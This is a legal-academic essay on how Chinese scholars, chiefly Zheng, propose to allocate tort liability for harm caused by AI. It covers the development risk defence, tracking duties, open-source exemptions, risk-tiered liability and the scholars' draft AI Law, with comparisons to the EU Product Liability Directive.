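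The case for a generous defence rests largely on innovation. Hu Yuancong (2020), who teaches at the same university as Zheng, argues in *人工智能产品发展风险抗辩制度的理论冲突与平衡协调* that the law must establish the defence for AI products. Hu wants the law to encourage the industry while restraining harmful products. This requires balancing, among other things, safety against utility, fairness against efficiency, and a product's benefits to outsiders against the harm it does them.

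The point about outsiders can support arguments for or against the defence. A program that detects tumours benefits many people who never pay its developer, so making the developer pay for every unknowable harm might discourage a product that saves lives. But a patient whose tumour the program missed is also an outsider, and under the defence that patient bears the loss while others benefit. The developer can insure against such losses or spread them among its customers by raising prices, which an injured patient usually can't do.

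Zhang Hongtao and Zhang Han (2024), in *生成式人工智能产品责任认定研究*, would go further in the industry's favour. They propose fault liability for generative AI, and would use the existing level of technology to judge whether the companies behind it were at fault.

Zheng would keep the defence but limit it by the AI's level of risk and by a tracking duty. The simplest way to use risk levels would be to deny the defence for high-risk AI and allow it for the rest. This would fit Zheng's proposal elsewhere that high-risk AI should carry no-fault liability. But two people with the same injury, from equally undiscoverable defects, could then get different results because a regulator had put the products in different classes. Xu Rongling (2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正*, makes the broader objection that rules built on risk classes confuse administrative law with tort law.

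### The tracking duty

A tracking duty requires the producer to monitor a product after release and act on dangers that appear. Article 1206 of the Civil Code already imposes part of this duty. If a defect comes to light after release, the producer must promptly stop sales, warn users, recall the product or take similar measures, and it is liable for the additional harm if it acts late or inadequately. But Article 1206 doesn't expressly require the producer to look for defects, so a company might benefit from not reading its accident reports.

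Suppose a producer puts a mower on the market in March, when nobody could have known that its camera can mistake a bare foot for grass in heavy dew. The mower injures one neighbour in April, researchers publish the finding in June, and the mower injures a second neighbour in August. The producer can defeat both claims with the development risk defence, which depends on what science could reveal in March. Article 1206 helps the second neighbour if the producer knew of the finding. A tracking duty would help that neighbour even if the producer had missed the finding, because the producer should have been looking for such research. The first neighbour would still get no compensation, because that injury happened before the finding was published.

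The duty is easier to perform for AI than for most products. Huang Chenchen, writing on criminal liability, notes that producers can control AI products in circulation directly through servers and networks, which the maker of a kettle can't do, and concludes that their duties should include disabling and repairing products remotely. But a mower that reports accidents also sends its producer data about someone's garden, and a hospital can't simply send its scans back to a developer. The legislature would need to specify what data producers may collect for this purpose and how long they must monitor their products.

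The EU reaches a similar result by changing the date of the test. Under Article 11, the manufacturer must show that the defect was undiscoverable when the product reached the market or during the period when the manufacturer controlled it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the company knew. If the mower's maker could still send updates in June, the second neighbour would have a strong answer to the defence. The first neighbour might also have an answer if a court read the words literally, but the court could well decide that knowledge gained after an injury doesn't count.

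Article 18 lets member states depart from the defence. They may keep existing rules that make producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new rules of this kind, but only for specific categories of product, and the rules must be proportionate and justified by the public interest. A state proposing a new rule must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. A country could use this power to remove the defence for diagnostic AI, for example, which would come close to Zheng's proposed limit for high-risk systems.

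### Open-source AI

Zheng sees no need for a separate open-source defence. Open-source developers publish their software so that anyone can use, change and share it, and many AI developers release models in a similar way.

Existing rules already protect many people who publish models. A student who uploads a tumour-spotting model for free has not made it for sale, so it may not be a product under Article 2 of the Product Quality Law. If a company builds the model into a commercial program, that company is the producer and can test the program before selling it. A special defence would mostly matter to businesses that publish a model and profit from it indirectly, for instance by charging hospitals for support. Publishing the code seems a poor reason to release them from liability to a patient, who gains nothing from being able to read it.

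Several of Zheng's co-drafters on the scholars' draft disagree, at least in part. In Yang and colleagues, Han Xuzhi argues that suppliers of open-source models can hardly control what others do with them, and that extra duties would damage an important part of the AI industry. Han would exclude free open-source supply from the AI Law and give open-source models a corresponding exemption from liability. Cheng Ying also favours exempting open-source models from legal liability. Zhang Linghan supports the draft's exemption for free open-source AI and would place liability on whoever builds on an open model, while the provider of the underlying model would keep an appropriate duty of care.

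Some of this is compatible with Zheng's view. The AI Law could exempt volunteers from risk assessments and reporting duties while the Product Quality Law continued to apply to anyone who sells a defective product. The conflict is over liability. Han's point about control is a good reason to protect developers from liability for harm that a later modification caused, but a weaker one when the defect was in the model from the start.

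Article 2 of the EU's revised directive excludes free and open-source software only if its developers make or supply it outside a commercial activity. Uploading code to a public repository isn't commercial in itself, but charging a price usually is, and so is taking personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's code into its product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in that code and the volunteer is not, which is close to the result Zheng's position would produce.

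Neither approach fully solves the problem of a hospital that downloads a volunteer's free model and runs it unchanged. No company sold the program, so the patient may have no producer to sue and would have to prove that the hospital was at fault for relying on it.

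## Dividing liability among developers, providers and users

A victim cannot rely on product liability if the AI had no defect or if the court classifies it as a service. A delivery robot may work as its maker intended and still knock over a pedestrian, and a fitness chatbot that recommends a dangerous exercise may not be a product. In *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* ("Identifying the Responsible Parties and Designing the Liability Rules for AI Applications"), Zheng proposes that the AI Law contain a separate form of liability for harm caused by AI in use.

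### Application liability

Zheng uses the term "application liability" for liability arising from the risks of deploying AI, whether in products or services. Under product liability, a pedestrian injured by a robot must show that it was unreasonably dangerous, whereas application liability depends more on who deployed the robot and how risky that type of AI is.

Chinese law already has something similar for cars. A pedestrian hit by a car normally claims against the driver and doesn't have to prove anything about the car. If the brakes were defective, the pedestrian can also sue the manufacturer. Ning and Li point out that traffic and medical liability rules can settle whether the driver's side or the hospital owes the victim money, but not which of the companies behind the AI should ultimately bear the loss.

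Covering services also makes it less important whether an AI system is classified as a product or a service. In the Hangzhou chatbot case, the user had to prove fault because the court considered the chatbot a service. Under application liability, a patient would have the same kind of claim whether a hospital downloaded its diagnostic program or used it through a website. But the classification would still matter, because Zheng uses it to decide whom the victim should sue.

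### Whom the victim should sue first

Zheng distinguishes developers, providers and users, and ranks them by three principles. The principle of relief favours holding liable whoever can compensate the victim. The "one-stop" principle gives the victim a single party to approach. The principle of risk presumably places liability on whoever creates or controls the danger. Zheng concludes that developers should not be the first to be held liable.

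Putting developers second in line makes sense because the pedestrian knows only the delivery firm whose logo is on the robot, while one company may have trained its vision model and another written its navigation software. Neither developer chose the street or the speed. A developer could still be held liable, since the delivery firm could pay the pedestrian and then recover the money from a developer whose mistake caused the accident.

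Zheng thinks the choice between providers and users has to be made separately for products and services. The three principles suggest one possible order of liability. For the robot, the user (the delivery firm) could be liable first, since it maintains the robot and decides where it goes. For the fitness chatbot, the provider could be liable first, since it runs the system on its own servers and the user is usually the person who gets hurt.

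Making users liable first would work badly for household products. The owner of a robotic mower may have no insurance and may not know what the mower has learned, so a neighbour whose foot it crushed would be better off suing the manufacturer. Such a rule would probably have to be limited to business users.

Ning and Li take a different view of developers. They would make the designer of a defective AI product liable without fault, alongside the producer and seller, and let the victim choose which of the three to claim against. They argue that AI design is so specialised that a separate company often does it, and that many accidents come from the design. In their example, a self-driving car learns to drift and causes an accident by drifting into a parking space. They would hold the designer responsible for not preventing the car from learning this.

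A company that paid the victim could then recover the money from the party ultimately responsible: the designer for a design defect, the producer for a manufacturing defect, the seller if it was at fault, or a hacker who sabotaged the system. If a user caused the harm by misusing the AI, the user would be liable instead, but not under product liability law.

Ning and Li disagree with Zheng less than they appear to, because they still require a defect. A designer whose software worked properly would owe the pedestrian nothing. Their rule is also useful when the company that sold the robot is insolvent and its designer is rich. Zheng's rule is simpler for the victim, but it satisfies the principle of relief only if the party that is liable first can pay.

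They disagree more fundamentally about users. Chinese law holds people liable for highly dangerous activities even when they are not at fault, and Ning and Li considered extending that rule to people who use or operate AI. They rejected it because users can't control an AI that makes its own decisions, so making them pay would not prevent accidents. That argument is fair for the owner of a mower but weaker for a delivery firm, which can choose quieter streets, run fewer robots or buy a safer model.

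### The firms liable under the EU directive

Article 8 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable. Recital 13 treats software developers as manufacturers, including providers of AI systems as defined in the EU's AI Act. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer integrated it or allowed its integration. A pedestrian in Europe could therefore sue the developer of a defective vision model directly, which is closer to Ning and Li's proposal than to Zheng's.

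If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also turn to other firms:

- the importer;
- the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU;
- a fulfilment company that stores, packs or ships the product, if there is no importer or representative in the EU;
- a distributor, if the victim cannot identify any of these firms in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

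Some online marketplaces are liable on the same terms as distributors. The list of liable parties serves the principle of relief well, since at least one company is nearly always within reach of a European court. But it doesn't provide a single point of claim, because several firms may be liable for the same harm, and the victim can demand full compensation from any of them.

The directive's list of liable parties does not include users. The delivery firm would be liable under the directive only if it became a manufacturer, for example by substantially modifying the robot outside the original maker's control and then putting it into service. Otherwise, the pedestrian's claim against the firm depends on national law.

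### The three tiers

Zheng argues that a single liability standard for all AI would be too inflexible, and proposes matching the standard to the level of risk. The examples in this table are illustrative and assume that regulators have put each system in the class shown.

| Class | Liability | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | No-fault | A delivery robot slides on ice and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The delivery firm must pay even if it was careful and the robot had no defect. |
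| Limited-risk | Presumed fault | A fitness chatbot recommends a lift that injures a user's back. The provider must pay unless it can show that it took proper care, for instance by testing the advice and asking about old injuries. |
| Low-risk | Fault | An AI-controlled garden sprinkler floods a neighbour's cellar. The neighbour must prove that someone was careless, such as an owner who ignored leak warnings. |

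Zheng argues for no-fault liability in the top tier because it would compensate victims fully, distribute the technology's risks fairly, and avoid conflicts within the liability system. The first two reasons are strong in the pedestrian's case, since the delivery firm profits from every trip and can insure against the occasional accident, while the pedestrian gains nothing from the robot and might otherwise bear the whole cost of a broken leg.

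The lower tiers are harder to reconcile with existing law. If a software bug made the sprinkler flood the cellar, the neighbour could already sue the sprinkler's manufacturer without proving fault, because Article 1202 of the Civil Code applies to defective products of every risk level. If Zheng's tiers replaced that rule, people harmed by low-risk products would lose that right. But Zheng's 2025 article distinguishes product liability from application liability, which suggests that the two would coexist.

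In that case, the lower tiers would matter mainly when a product had no defect, when the defendant neither made nor sold it, or when the AI was a service. Suppose one company sells a sprinkler with built-in control software, another sells a subscription that controls people's existing sprinklers, and the same bug in each floods a neighbour's cellar. The first neighbour can rely on no-fault product liability, but the second may have to prove carelessness if a court considers the subscription a service. Zheng wants to avoid conflicts within the system, but this one would remain below the top tier.

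The difference may be smaller in court than in the written law. Judges deciding whether software has a design defect often have to consider what a safer design would have looked like, which is close to considering whether the developer took enough care. Even so, the first neighbour doesn't need to know who made the mistake or why, which can decide the outcome of a case.

### What users must do

Zheng's *人工智能使用者的立法定位及其三维规制* (2025) ("The Legislative Position of AI Users and Its Three-Dimensional Regulation") examines the people and organisations that use AI. Whether someone is a user depends on what they do with the system, and a user can become a provider or developer. For example, a hospital that retrains a tumour-spotting program on its own scans and offers it to local clinics has arguably become both a developer and a provider.

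Zheng would give users rights to information, equal treatment, control and data, in a separate chapter of the AI Law. In return, they would have four duties. For a hospital with a tumour-spotting program, these might mean the following:

- **Reasonable use:** it runs a program built for adults only on adults' scans.
- **Risk management:** it checks how well the program works with its own scanners.
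- **Supervision:** it gives radiologists enough time to review the results.
- **Information:** it tells patients that it uses the program.

A breach could lead to a fine, which Zheng would adjust to the user's nature, type and size, so that a village clinic would not face the same penalty as a hospital chain. An injured patient who had to prove fault could also use the breach as evidence. If the program were in the no-fault tier, the patient wouldn't need to show a breach, but one could still affect how the hospital and the developer shared the cost.

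Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) also vary the duties by type of user in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*. They start from a general freedom to use generative AI. Ordinary users would normally have to label AI content and check the results. Businesses would sometimes owe their customers disclosure and explanations. Professional users who could cause serious risks would also have to manage those risks, control the quality of input data and keep the system up to date.

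Zheng would vary a user's civil liability according to whether the claim concerns product or application liability, how risky the AI is, and whether it assists or replaces a human. For example, if a program assists a radiologist, a court can examine how carefully the radiologist worked, but if it replaces the radiologist, no human has read the scan, so the hospital can be at fault only in how it chose, maintained or monitored the program.

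Any rule based on users' fault has a problem when a robot replaces a human worker. If a human courier carelessly knocks over a pedestrian, the courier's employer must pay under Article 1191 of the Civil Code. If a robot courier makes the same mistake, there may be no careless employee and therefore no liability. Some scholars would therefore treat the robot like an employee and hold the firm liable for the robot's conduct.

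Cao Jianfeng rejects that idea in *Who is responsible for AI accidents*. Cao argues that when factories replaced workers with machines, the victim of a malfunction would hold the machine's manufacturer responsible, and that AI is just a more advanced tool. Cao expects users' duties to shrink as they lose control over AI, and providers' liability to become central. But the manufacturer is liable only if the machine was defective, whereas Zheng's top tier would help the pedestrian even without a defect, if the robot counted as high-risk.

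### The scholars' draft

The scholars' draft of the AI Law has milder compensation rules than those Zheng proposes alone. It has no tier of no-fault liability. Its strictest rule, in Article 85, makes the provider of "critical AI" liable unless it can prove it was not at fault. An English translation of the draft is available as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

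| Class of AI | Zheng's tiers | Provider under the draft | User under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (Zheng) or critical (draft) | No-fault | Presumed fault | Fault |
| Limited-risk | Presumed fault | Breach of the law's duties | Fault |
| Low-risk | Fault | Breach of the law's duties | Fault |

The classes in the first row overlap only partly. Critical AI covers both systems that can seriously affect people and foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) above a certain size or scale of use. A model could therefore be critical because of the computing power behind it, even if people mostly used it for low-risk tasks. The difference from Zheng's article may reflect compromise with the other drafters more than a change in Zheng's views.

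Article 88 sensibly handles the overlap with product liability. If the provider or user of an AI product is also its producer and seller, the victim may choose between the AI Law and the product liability rules. Providers and users who compensate a victim for a defective product can recover the money from its producer and seller. The neighbour with the flooded cellar would therefore keep the no-fault claim against the sprinkler's manufacturer.

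Under Article 90 of the draft, a company that builds on a foundation model normally bears the liability. The model's provider shares it only if the provider failed to act when it knew, or should have known, that others were using the model illegally. Providers of open-source models are exempt. This fits Zheng's view that victims should not have to start with the company furthest from the accident. The rule is less suitable when the model itself is unsafe, because the provider shares liability only if someone else uses the model illegally.

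Article 91 lets victims claim directly from an insurer if the provider or user has cover, and the wrongdoer pays any shortfall. But Article 26 only encourages companies to buy insurance. A small provider could still cause serious injuries and be unable to compensate the victims, whatever standard of liability applied.

Article 95 excludes AI used for personal or family affairs, so the mower's owner would remain under the ordinary rules of the Civil Code. This avoids imposing professional duties on householders.

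### Should risk classes determine liability?

Xu objects that risk classes confuse administrative law with tort law, which have different purposes. The EU grades AI by risk so that regulators know which systems need the most supervision. Xu thinks tort law should start from the interest that the defendant harmed, because the law protects some interests, such as life and health, more strongly than others. Xu says that putting technological risk above these differences in protection leaves everyone unsure of their liability.

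Under the EU's AI Act, many hiring programs are high-risk because they can discriminate, while a fitness chatbot would often face only transparency duties. If China adopted similar classes along with Zheng's tiers, an applicant who missed an interview because of a harmless-looking software error could claim without proving fault, but a chatbot user with a permanent back injury would lose if the provider proved that it had been careful. That result is hard to defend, since the injured user lost more.

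Zheng partly anticipates this objection by arguing that tiers follow the general principles of tort law. Tort law already takes risk into account in its rules on highly dangerous activities, such as handling explosives. But those rules concern physical danger, whereas regulators have many other reasons to supervise a system closely. Zheng's top tier would be easier to justify if the legislature drew up a separate list for liability, limited to AI that can seriously injure people.

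Xu accepts that AI poses problems for ordinary tort law because the harm can be severe, those responsible may well escape a lawsuit, and information is expensive to obtain. Xu would leave such risks mainly to regulators where the public interest is at stake, with only limited general provisions in tort law. Regulation would help prevent accidents, but regulators don't normally compensate the people who get hurt. The cost of information is also a good reason to relieve victims of having to prove fault, as Zheng proposes for the top two tiers.

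A different objection comes from Cao, who works at the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent and lists Zheng's product liability article as a reference. Cao argues that "high-risk" AI may be safer than the human activity it replaces, so it doesn't resemble the unusually dangerous activities for which the law traditionally imposes no-fault liability. If delivery robots injured half as many pedestrians as human couriers do, Zheng's rule could still make robots more expensive, because a firm would pay for every robot accident but only for courier accidents where the courier was at fault.

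That is a real cost, but the robot firm might still pay less in total if couriers were at fault in most of their accidents. The law imposes no-fault liability even where there is no exceptional danger, as in product liability. Such liability can also be based on who profits from a risk and who can insure against it.

Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, agrees with Cao that a "high-risk" label alone cannot justify strict liability. Wu would keep fault as the general rule, use presumptions of fault sparingly, and help victims through transparency duties and disclosure of evidence. These measures could help the user of the fitness chatbot find out whether the provider had tested its advice. They would not help the pedestrian on the icy pavement, because everyone had been careful and there would be no fault to prove.

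Zheng has more support in Europe on this point. In July 2025 the European Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study by Andrea Bertolini for its Legal Affairs Committee. Bertolini recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. This closely resembles Zheng's top tier and one-stop principle. The study's recommendations have not become EU law, and even the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability.

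Zheng's top two tiers would need legislation. As Ning and Li explain, fault is the general rule in Chinese tort law, and courts can presume fault or dispense with it only where a statute says so. According to IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the Supreme People's Court has since issued opinions that make ordinary fault liability the default for AI-related torts nationwide and hold developers, providers or users responsible according to their conduct and the applicable law. Under that default, the pedestrian could still sue the manufacturer of a defective robot, but would have to prove fault to recover from the delivery firm.
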